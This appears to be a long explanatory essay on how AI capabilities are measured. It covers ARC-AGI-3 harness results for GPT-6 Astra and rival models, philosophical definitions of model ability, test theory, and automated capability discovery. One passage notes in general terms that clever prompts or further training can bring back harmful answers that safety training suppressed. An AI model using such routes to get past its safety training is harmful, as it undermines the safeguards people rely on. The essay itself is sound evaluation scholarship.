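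The other problem was that the harness deleted the oldest messages when the input passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the input can hold about 42 frames. People need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of `vc33`, so a model that took as many could lose the level's first frames before it finished. It might then repeat early experiments or forget a rule it had tested in them.

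OpenAI's second change was compaction. When the input gets too long, the software replaces older material with a summary, and the model continues with that. For `cd82`, a few lines about the keys and the target could replace dozens of frames. A summary can leave out something important or preserve a mistake, but it can also keep the rules of a game in the input long after the frames have been removed.

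With both settings, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI's limit was 175,000 tokens rather than characters, but a cell usually takes one token, so the model could see about as much either way. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

The 38.3% isn't directly comparable with official scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* put it above Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, the record at the time. But Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games, run with the official harness. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize also only had time to test Opus 5 at high reasoning effort, one step below the highest setting in its tests of the model.

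### GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer supplies, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. Neither harness gives models extra tools, such as a way to run code, unless ARC Prize declares them.

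These are the scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run to the nearest hundred dollars, by the amount of reasoning that the testers requested:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
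| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

News reports usually gave the best score from each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from different levels of effort. The harnesses differ by 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 points at high effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences between the Provider Adapter scores may be chance, but the gap between the harnesses is far too large and consistent to be chance.

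Reasoning effort mattered a great deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. This makes sense if much of the extra reasoning with the Standard harness went into redoing work the model had already done.

The bottom row is the most surprising. With reasoning set to none, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to retain, but the Provider Adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must have caused most of that gain. On the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning, possibly because it wrote more of its thinking in its replies, which the harness kept, when it couldn't reason privately.

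The Provider Adapter was cheaper because the model read and wrote less. Across 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. They were still expensive compared with human testers. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

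At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more experiments than people even after they could solve the games.

On the Standard harness, where its own notes were its main memory, Astra invented a kind of shorthand. In the game `s5i5`, it recorded a plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. The numbers 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms, and the line lists the changes in the order Astra would make them. Other models had done similar things, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

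OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score of 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, with a footnote saying that Astra had run with two changed settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol.

The title of that article overstates the case, though. The two settings alone didn't produce 99.9%, since Sol scored 38.3% with the same two settings in July, although that was on the public games. Astra also scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, about eight times Sol's score on that harness. The model had improved a great deal, and the harness determined how much of the improvement appeared in the score.

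### The November models

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, the first perfect score that ARC Prize had verified (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the Standard harness (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

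On the one harness that both models used, Fable 5.2 scored almost nine points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although GPT-6.2 Astra's highest score overall was 100% and Fable 5.2's was 79%. Fable 5.2's lead on the shared harness doesn't show that it is better at learning games, because it may just keep better notes. The best score on the Standard harness rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months without the Provider Adapter.

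### Claims from harness developers

Other developers have reported scores near 100% with their own harnesses. They are promoting their own software, and those who name the games used the public ones. They have little choice, because ARC Prize doesn't release the other two sets for general academic use (*Schema*, 2026).

Schema is a harness in which the model writes a program that imitates the game. The model checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, corrects the program, and uses it to plan. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The scoring was generous because, after a first run, they repeated every game that had scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the higher score.

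Even so, Sol's results allow a rare comparison of one model on the same 25 games with three harnesses. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and 95.35% with Schema. Some of the gain from 38.3% to 95.35% may come from the repeated runs and from designers who could study the games. But a harness can't write a correct program for a game by itself, so Sol evidently could work out most of the rules when it had a way to store and test its theories.

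Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for Claude Opus 5 used with a kit for building agents. The kit's developers call their harness minimal, but it let the model search a complete log of the game and write and run its own programs. The model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games, the same number as in the public set. The article compares the result with Opus 5's official score of 30.16%, which comes from the semi-private games. TNW also mentions an Nvidia harness with which Opus 5 completed every level, but doesn't state which games it played.

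ARC Prize itself tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a route, then wrote more programs for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, and doesn't compare them directly with results from its human tests, in which participants had neither a computer to program nor a notepad.

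The competition gives better evidence about custom harnesses, because the entrants can't see the test games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model running on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tests its guesses with a few actions at a time. It saves confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts in files, which it can still open after the earlier conversation is gone. Frieder attributes the result to many combined choices, including further training of the model, so the score doesn't measure what the files add.

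An agent can delete old messages and still do well. The Duck, which won the competition's first milestone prize, continually drops its oldest messages (ARC Prize, 2026). But it also works in a running Python session, where the state of the game is available as variables. Its developers found that their handmade tools lowered its performance, while better models and a mix of images and text helped.

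### One neutral setup or each developer's own

ARC Prize originally objected to harnesses built specially for its games. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some for three public games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of `tr87` but left it at 0% on `bp35`. ARC Prize took this as evidence that such a harness contains its designers' understanding of particular kinds of game, so a score achieved with one is a poor measure of how well the model handles new kinds.

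That is a good reason to exclude custom harnesses from the official scores, but it doesn't apply to retained reasoning or compaction, because neither contains information about the games and OpenAI uses both in ordinary products. Chollet accepted this after OpenAI published its results. The Decoder quotes him as ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings "that are available to all API users". He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

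The two sides still disagree about which setup should be the main one. ARC Prize wants a neutral harness so that every model faces the same conditions and one company's better memory software can't cause a difference in scores. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, able to learn anything a person can as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. Another advantage of the notes is that anyone can read them, while even ARC Prize can't see the private reasoning that OpenAI's software carries from one turn to the next.

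But the same conditions aren't equally hard for every model. When the harness deletes private thinking, a model that does most of its thinking there loses more than one that writes its plans in its replies. The comparison with people is also uneven, because ARC Prize's testers could remember why they had pressed a key, even though they had no notepad.

OpenAI argues that testers should run a model the way its developer trained and deployed it. OpenAI trains its models to continue from their earlier reasoning and from summaries, and ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex, work that way too. On this view, the Standard harness tests the model under conditions most of its users never encounter. The jumps in Sol's score on the public games and Astra's on the semi-private games support this argument.

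However, OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, and its advice to compare models using its recommended settings is hard to apply to other companies' models, which need different software. A tester also can't easily tell whether a higher score comes from the model or from a better method of summarising.

Companies also change how they deploy a model. When OpenAI launched Astra, Codex users could already switch on an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier conversation instead of relying on repeated summaries. OpenAI planned to make this the default for Astra within weeks. A score from one month may therefore describe a setup that most customers have stopped using by the next month.

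ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to someone who plans to use Astra in ChatGPT. A programmer whose software keeps only the model's visible replies can expect results closer to the Standard score, and may be able to improve them considerably by changing the software.

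## What it means to say that a model can do something

ARC Prize's two best scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, are both correct, and both come from the same weights. The statement "Astra can learn unfamiliar games" doesn't specify a harness, so which score should be used to support it depends on what "can" means. Philosophers have long argued about what the word means for people, and some of them have now applied the argument to models. Other researchers have borrowed from the theory of exams, which deals with what a score shows about the test-taker.

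### Queries, success conditions and background conditions

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They explain the parts of this definition using an invented person, Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

To find out, a tester hands Kevin some vases. Each vase is a query, an occasion for him to show the ability. The success condition is that his verdict matches what the tester already knows about the vase. Harding and Sharadin call the choice of queries and success conditions an operationalisation construct, and it can be a bad way to test the ability. If all the vases are from the Yuan dynasty, the tester learns little about how well Kevin judges Ming vases, unless the two kinds are similar. To test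 whether a model can add, a query could be a pair of numbers such as 23 and 34, and the success condition would be that the model writes 57.

A benchmark turns one such choice into a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule. Harding and Sharadin don't define capabilities by benchmark scores, because most capabilities, such as organising a particular person's calendar, have no benchmark.

The lighting in the room and the time Kevin gets with each vase are background conditions, the things a tester holds fixed around the subject. A model has many more of them. At its core is a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a number for every token in its vocabulary $V$:

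$$p_\theta : (x_1, \dots, x_n) \mapsto \mathbf{z} \in \mathbb{R}^{|V|}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and a higher number makes a token more likely to come next. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with this function alone. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the software that cuts text into tokens, the rule for choosing the next token, any content filter, the harness, and the prompt. A single query can produce many prompts, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

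A good definition has to account for luck and for the conditions under which a model is tested. A program that picks every token at random could write a correct proof, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems, so the success has to be reliable. A failure may also come from the conditions, just as a person who fails at a task because the lights went out still has the skill.

The third complication is that a model can succeed for the wrong reason. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the answer will be right even though the model hasn't added the numbers. This happens in real tests too. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether one statement follows from another, largely because it used shortcuts such as answering yes when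 the two shared enough words.

According to Harding and Sharadin, most researchers use a simpler definition, under which a model can do X if it reliably succeeds at X in some set of background conditions. This accounts for luck and bad conditions but not for memorised answers, so Harding and Sharadin add a condition. On their definition, a model can do X if, in some set of background conditions, it is reliably true across queries that the model succeeds at X whenever being directed at X is the best explanation of its output.

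### Trying without intentions

Harding and Sharadin use "trying" to mean "being directed at X", which doesn't require the model to have intentions. They propose testing for this by changing the input and watching the output. The output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the tester changes something that matters to X, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

Suppose the model has answered 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, but not when the tester writes "plus" instead of the sign. A model told to answer 57 fails because it still writes 57 after the numbers change. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails because its answer varies even when the question stays the same.

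A model can attempt a task and fail. The model that wrote `morv(a=3, b="BR")` for a three-kilogram box to Brazil got the price for three grams. It writes `JP` instead when the box is going to Japan, and it writes the same call when the customer rewords the request. By this test, it is trying to find the price and failing, which is evidence that it lacks the ability. A refusal would have been evidence of neither ability nor inability.

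In a full evaluation, the tester generates many queries and runs them under several sets of background conditions. For each set of conditions, the tester uses a test chosen in advance to discard outputs that weren't attempts at the task. The model can do the task if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions.

Harding and Sharadin use the distinction between trying and succeeding to explain what safety training does. Developers often train a model on people's preferences so that it refuses harmful requests, but a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the harmful answers back. On their account, the training has mostly changed how often the model tries, not whether it succeeds when it does. Similarly, they say that demonstrations help a model attempt the right task, while step-by-step written reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

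### Objections to the definition

The rule for discarding outputs can hide failures. Suppose a model gets 100 sums. On 40 easy ones its answers are stable, and 38 are right. On 60 hard ones its answers change with the wording, and 6 are right. The test doesn't count the answers to the hard sums as attempts, so the tester discards them, and the success rate rises from 44% to 95%. But the model may have changed its answers because it couldn't do the sums. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by warning testers not to make general claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of queries. In this case the tester could claim only that the model can do easy sums. This safeguard works only if testers report how many outputs they discarded and which ones.

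The test also doesn't suit every capability. In translation, any change to the text matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. And a test of behaviour can't distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. Harding and Sharadin accept both points and suggest that researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model, for example to check whether it represents the properties the task depends on.

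An older objection concerns subjects that can't try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, in which a man has a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. Similarly, if a model's safety training were perfect, no prompt could make it try to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would probably say that the training had removed the ability.

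Harding and Sharadin reply that they can fix their account with a condition from Mandelkern and colleagues, who require that some suitable action be "practically available" to the subject. They measure availability for a language model by the probability that it writes a text that counts as the action. After perfect safety training, that probability would be close to zero.

Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the repair fails for people. Mandelkern and colleagues typically count an action as available if the person could reasonably decide to do it. But a man who doesn't know about his phobia could decide to take a red sweet and still be unable to try. Kittle also finds the approach circular. On the usual view, trying is acting, and calling it trying only leaves open whether the action succeeds. Explaining who can try therefore already explains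 who can act, and the rest of the definition adds nothing.

This criticism has less force against the version for models. A tester can check how changing the input affects the output without first knowing what the model can do, and can estimate a probability without asking what the model could reasonably decide. But probabilities come in degrees, so the definition doesn't settle whether a model can write hate speech if it does so once in a million attempts to provoke it. Harding and Sharadin let the required reliability vary with the capability, because even a single occurrence may be a concern for some harmful capabilities.

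Kittle also points out that people say "can" of things that don't try at all, such as an asteroid that can cause a mass extinction. This is evidence against including trying in the word's general meaning, but Harding and Sharadin claim only to explain what it means when applied to models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "ability" for agents, meaning beings that act. On that usage, a glass has only dispositions, such as being fragile, and so does a model that isn't an agent. The choice of term makes little difference to a tester. A glass packed in foam is still fragile although it won't break when struck, and a model behind a content filter similarly keeps an ability that its users never see.

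### Whether the harness belongs to the model

Harding and Sharadin say that what counts as part of a model is largely a matter of convention. They include whatever stays the same in every test of the model. ARC Prize tested Astra with different harnesses, so by this rule the harness is not part of the model. Harding and Sharadin make an exception for software that combines many calls to a model in complicated ways, which they would treat as creating a new model.

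Drawing the line at the weights is difficult in practice because, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, developers train models with particular harnesses. OpenAI trains its models to continue from their earlier reasoning, so Astra's weights already contain habits that depend on one kind of harness.

Philosophers distinguish narrow abilities, which depend only on a subject's internal makeup, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Two copies of Astra in different harnesses have the same narrow abilities but different wide ones. Since the weights can't produce text without some surrounding software, every test measures a wide ability, and testers have to infer the narrow one.

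A benchmark score can understate or overstate what a model can do. According to *When Agents Fail* (2026), a harness that is hard to use may prevent a model from showing its abilities, while one with a lot of support for a particular task may do part of the work itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an existing benchmark whose harness did so much of the task that the score reflected the harness's work instead of the model's. The scoring was also faulty. When the researchers corrected only the scoring, all the models tied, and when they corrected only the harness, the scores misrepresented the differences between the models. They had to correct both before the score measured the models' performance.

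One solution is to assign the score to the combination of model and harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines this combination as an agent, then swaps harnesses while keeping the model, the tasks and the time limit fixed. This lets the researchers divide the variation in scores among the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and chance differences between repeated runs. A model and harness interact when the harness helps that model more than it helps another. In experiments by Jacovi and colleagues, for example, one way of connecting a search engine helped GPT-3 and hurt a Google model. When interactions are large, a ranking of models may hold only for the harness used to produce it.

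*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model in different harnesses. Papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful progress between models.

### Getting from a score to an ability

Even with the harness fixed, a score isn't the same as an ability. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that a score is evidence of capability only given a theory of what capability is and how it produces answers. Researchers who report an average score usually rely on such a theory without stating it.

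The theory behind most benchmark scores is classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human exams in the early twentieth century:

$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon$$

Here $\phi$ is the observed score, $\theta$ is the true score (the model's ability, not its weights) and $\epsilon$ is a random error. The errors average zero and are unrelated to ability, so if a model could take many equivalent versions of a test, its average score would approach $\theta$. Every question counts equally, so capability is average performance on the kind of question the test contains.

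Item response theory treats ability as a hidden quantity that makes right answers more or less likely. In its simplest common form, the probability of a right answer to question $i$ is

$$\Pr(\phi_i = 1 \mid \theta) = \sigma(a_i\theta - b_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A higher $b_i$ means a question is harder for every model. The discrimination, $a_i$, determines how strongly success depends on ability. When $a_i$ is high, strong models nearly always succeed and weak ones nearly always fail. Both have a fair chance when it is low, perhaps because the question is ambiguous or easy to guess.

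Two models can have the same accuracy and still get different ability estimates. In this invented example, $b_i$ is 0 for every task:

| Task | Discrimination $a_i$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | 2 | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.5 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | 0.5 | Wrong | Right |

Both models score 50%, so classical test theory treats them as equal. Under item response theory, the usual estimate is the value of $\theta$ that makes the observed answers most probable. It satisfies

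$$\sum_i a_i\phi_i = \sum_i a_i\,\sigma(a_i\theta)$$

The left side is $2 + 2 = 4$ for model A and $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ for model B. The right side is $4\sigma(2\theta) + \sigma(0.5\theta)$, which equals 4 when $\theta \approx 0.86$ and 1 when $\theta \approx -0.86$. A model with ability 0.86 would succeed on tasks 1 and 2 about 85% of the time and on tasks 3 and 4 about 61% of the time. Failures on tasks 3 and 4 are therefore only weak evidence against model A. (Four tasks are far too few for a real estimate.)

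If all the questions have the same discrimination, two models with equal accuracy on the same questions always get the same ability estimate, even if one model got harder questions right. Difficulty affects the estimate when the sets of questions differ. Jo and Wilson found that a small Qwen model had equal accuracy on two sets of questions but a higher estimated ability on the harder set.

The values of $a_i$ and $b_i$ usually come from the answers of many earlier test-takers. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes an alternative in which a language model rates each task on fixed scales for how much of each ability it demands. Researchers then look at how the tested model's success rate falls as the demands rise. On this view, a capability is a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and having more of it never makes success less likely. This definition,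 unlike Harding and Sharadin's, doesn't mention trying.

Other theories divide ability into separate skills, and the same wrong answers can have different explanations under different theories. In Jo and Wilson's experiments, small models did badly at choosing a film similar to four others. Under one theory, only weak social reasoning could explain this, so the models scored low on that skill. Under another theory, which added world knowledge as a skill, gaps in that knowledge explained more of the failures, and the models scored much higher on social reasoning.

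### Errors that do not average out

All these theories originally described people, and they assume that mistakes are mostly random. Jo and Wilson argue that this is false for models, whose performance also shifts systematically with the conditions of the test. They extend classical test theory with further terms:

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

The term $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the wording of question $i$, and $r(h)$ is the effect of settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The term $g(c)$ is the effect of the context, such as the system prompt, and includes much of what a harness does. Harding and Sharadin call the wording, settings and context background conditions.

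A longer test reduces only some of these errors. If the random errors are independent, quadrupling the number of questions roughly halves their average. But the settings and context are usually the same for every question, so their effects stay in the average however long the test is. If a harness lowers a model's score by 30 points on average by deleting its reasoning, it will still do so on a test with ten times as many games of the same kind.

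A benchmark normally has one wording per question, and the same people or software write all of them, so the effects of wording may not cancel out across questions. If their style happens to suit a model, the model benefits throughout the test. Testers can reduce this problem by writing many versions of each question. The average over the versions approaches $\theta_i + \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the bias that remains because the versions don't match the ways people would naturally ask. Nobody knows all of those ways, so nobody can be sure that $\delta_i$ is zero.

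Jo and Wilson measured the effect with seven small models and eight kinds of question, rewording each question 20 ways and varying the order of the answer options. Accuracy with the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In a rhyming task, a Llama model scored below its average with the original wording, while a larger Qwen model scored above its average. In a task about causes, the smaller of two Qwen models did better than the larger one with the original wording but worse with the rewordings. The same was true of two Gemma models.

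Some of these shifts may come from faulty questions. The original version of a sample rhyming question asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". The reworded version offers "bear" and "wear", both of which rhyme with it. The models are also small and old. In a quick check with GPT-4.1, which is stronger but also old by now, the shifts on film recommendations were between 0 and about 8 points. How large the shifts are for the frontier models of late 2026 is unknown, although the gap between Astra's two scores shows that context can still have a very large effect.

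The results also create a problem for the test of trying. When individual questions were reworded, the small models' results differed from their average by 10 to 50 points, though some of that was probably chance. A strict tester who requires the same answer after every harmless rewording would have to discard many of these outputs, including correct ones.

Jo and Wilson consider the reply that developers need benchmarks for quick comparisons, not for measuring hidden abilities. They accept this use but point out that it still requires assumptions about which differences matter. The reply is reasonable when a developer compares two versions of one product in the same setup, because many of the biases will be similar and partly cancel. It is much weaker for models from different companies, which may respond differently to the same wording or harness. Jo and Wilson also consider the view that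 a benchmark only has to predict results in real use. They agree that these results are the final test, but argue that a theory helps explain what the benchmark predicts.

### Four meanings of "can"

The word "can" in a claim about a model has at least four meanings, and the same test results often make the claim true under one meaning and false under another.

A claim about what a model does in a default setup is incomplete unless it names the default. Astra scores 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, but the default in ChatGPT is closer to the setup that produced 99.9%.

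"Can" may mean **the best result that testers get with a stated amount of effort**. For Astra this is 99.9%, the highest of twelve scores from two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, with one run each. The 62.7% is also a best result, but from a smaller search that included only the Standard harness. This meaning is the closest to what testers find when they follow Harding and Sharadin's procedure, because they can try only some of the possible conditions.

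What a model can do may mean **the best result that any future effort could obtain**. Their definition literally means this, since it requires only that suitable conditions exist, whether or not anyone has found them. A test can establish only a minimum for that result. Better harnesses kept raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, with no change to the weights. Astra has almost no room left to improve on the semi-private games.

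This meaning needs a limit on outside help, because almost any model could score 100% with a harness that contained the solutions. The test of trying provides that limit, because a model that was copying a stored solution would make the same moves even if someone changed the rules of the game. Some cases are harder to judge, such as the Duke University harness that helped Claude Opus 4.6 with one game but not another. The model may well have been trying in the first game, but with strategies that people had worked out for it.

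**What a given user can do with the model.** Harding and Sharadin treat this as a separate question and leave it for other work. They point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to make malware with a model that couldn't make it alone. A content filter can also keep users from an ability that the model has. Neither of Astra's scores measures what users can do with the model, because no users took part. A study could measure this directly by giving the model to some people and seeing what difference it makes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, class such studies as evaluations of impact, not capability.

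| Meaning of "Astra can play these games" | Evidence from the semi-private games | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|
| In a default setup | 62.7% with the Standard harness | A buyer with a similar setup |
| With a stated effort | 99.9%, the best of twelve runs | A scientist comparing models |
| With any future effort | At least about 99.9% | A safety assessor |
| In the hands of a given user | None | A buyer |

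### Choosing the right meaning

A buyer wants to know what their own staff will get out of the model with their software and budget. If no study of similar users exists, the best substitute is a score from a similar setup. TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system rather than to the model on sale, but it notes that any developer can use the same memory features.

How much a test result tells a buyer also depends on the buyer's tasks. A test has what psychologists call ecological validity if it resembles the conditions in which people will use the ability, and few companies need an agent to solve puzzle games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Astra's jump on that test did not carry over to every kind of work. TNW reports that on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61 at launch, the same as the model it replaced.

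A scientist comparing models needs the best result each model can reach with a stated effort, and that effort has to be fair to each model. One way to be fair is to test every model under the same conditions. HELM, a large evaluation project that began in 2022, used the same prompts for every model, on the grounds that prompts are part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin argue that each model should instead be tested under the conditions in which it does best, because the same conditions can hinder one model more than another.

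In an example from Kittle, Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. If both take the test with heavy metal playing, only Mary will seem able to do it.

Harding and Sharadin's argument is the stronger one for claims about which model is more capable, but the search for good conditions has to be equally thorough for every model. A company that tries 200 prompts on its own model and one on a rival's isn't making a fair comparison. The November scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't meet this standard, because only GPT-6.2 Astra has a score with a specially adapted harness. Identical conditions are still the right choice for a narrower question, such as which model does best when it has to rely on its own notes.

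A safety assessor needs to know the best result anyone could get from a model, since someone may find a better harness or prompt after its release. An assessor who had tested Astra only with the Standard harness would have underestimated it by 37 points. Nobody can try every harness, so Harding and Sharadin suggest briefly fine-tuning the model on the task. Strictly speaking, this creates a new model, because it changes the weights. But if the model can do the task after very little training, the original probably had the ability already, and the amount of training needed is a rough measure of how hard the ability is to bring out.

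## Using models to search for a new model's abilities

Harding and Sharadin's procedure can begin only after somebody has named an ability to test, such as adding numbers or playing a game. A benchmark has the same limit, because it measures only what its designers thought to test. People who try out a new model fill some of the gaps by accident. For example, they noticed that models could miscount the r's in "strawberry" or rank 9.11 above 9.9. A safety assessor can't rely on such accidents, since an ability nobody thought to test may be dangerous.

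In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used one model, the scientist, to invent tasks that explore what another model, the subject, can do. The same model can serve as both.

### A loop that invents tasks

The scientist writes each idea as a short Python program called a task family. It contains two similar tasks, the instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. A trivial family might ask the subject to repeat "Hello, world!" and check that the answer matches exactly. The search then repeats five steps:

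1. **Archive.** The software stores the task families found so far, starting with a few trivial ones. It shows the scientist a sample of them.
2. **Proposal.** The scientist writes a new family that should reveal something surprising. It sees how the subject does on a trial run and can revise the family up to five times, to correct mistakes or change the difficulty.
3. **Novelty filter.** The software finds the five most similar families in the archive. GPT-4o compares them with the new one and rejects it unless it is "interestingly new".
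4. **Attempt.** The subject makes five attempts, reasoning step by step before each answer.
5. **Scoring.** Program code checks answers that are simply right or wrong. For open-ended work such as a short story, GPT-4o acts as judge. A success rate of at least 60% counts as an ability, and the result goes into the archive.

### What GPT-4o found in itself

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. Of its 5,000 proposals, 1,330 passed the novelty filter. Software sorted these into 25 clusters, including code, poetry, recipes, legal texts and logic puzzles. By the automated scores, GPT-4o succeeded on all 41 families in the legal cluster but only 54.8% of those in advanced mathematics.

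Lu and colleagues report a cost of about $0.10 per task, but this is the cost per proposal. The whole run cost $450, or about $0.34 for each family that passed the filter. Either way, it is far cheaper than paying experts to write questions.

GPT-4o failed one surprisingly simple task. It had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. The answer is 12, but it wrote 10.

The most striking success was on a version of Einstein's riddle with 17 clues about five neighbours, their houses, drinks and pets. GPT-4o correctly answered that the Norwegian drinks water and the German keeps the fish. Lu and colleagues couldn't find this version online and took the result as a sign of strong multi-step reasoning. But the best-known version of the riddle has the same two answers, so GPT-4o could have memorised them. A better test would change the clues so that somebody else keeps the fish.

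Some of the other highlighted examples are doubtful too. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". Its answer began with "Dog", which Lu and colleagues count as a failure to follow simple instructions. But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so the sentence no longer contained "dog" by the third step. A program that followed the steps literally would have given the same answer.

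One supposed success at spatial reasoning involved a solid that cannot exist. GPT-4o read about its front, side and top views and described it as a pyramid. But the front view is 7 units high, a 4-unit square with a 3-unit-high triangle on top, while the side view is only 5 units high. A good answer would have pointed out that no solid fits both views.

### How far to trust the scores

Lu and colleagues paid people experienced with chatbots to check the tasks and the answers. These reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The next table compares their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with the automated scores, as shares of all the answers they checked.

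| | Automated score: right | Automated score: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People: right | 72.2% | 6.4% |
| People: wrong | 17.0% | 4.5% |

The paper sums up the agreement as an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines two shares. Precision is the share of answers scored as right that people also considered right, here $72.2/(72.2+17.0) \approx 0.81$. Recall is the share of answers people considered right that the automated scoring also passed, here $72.2/(72.2+6.4) \approx 0.92$. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

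$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.81 \times 0.92}{0.81 + 0.92} \approx 0.86$$

Lu and colleagues call this quite high, but a judge that passed every answer without reading it would score slightly higher. People considered about 79% of the answers right, so that judge would have a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.79 and an F1 of 0.88. F1 ignores cases where the judge and the people agree that an answer is wrong, so it can be high just because most answers are right.

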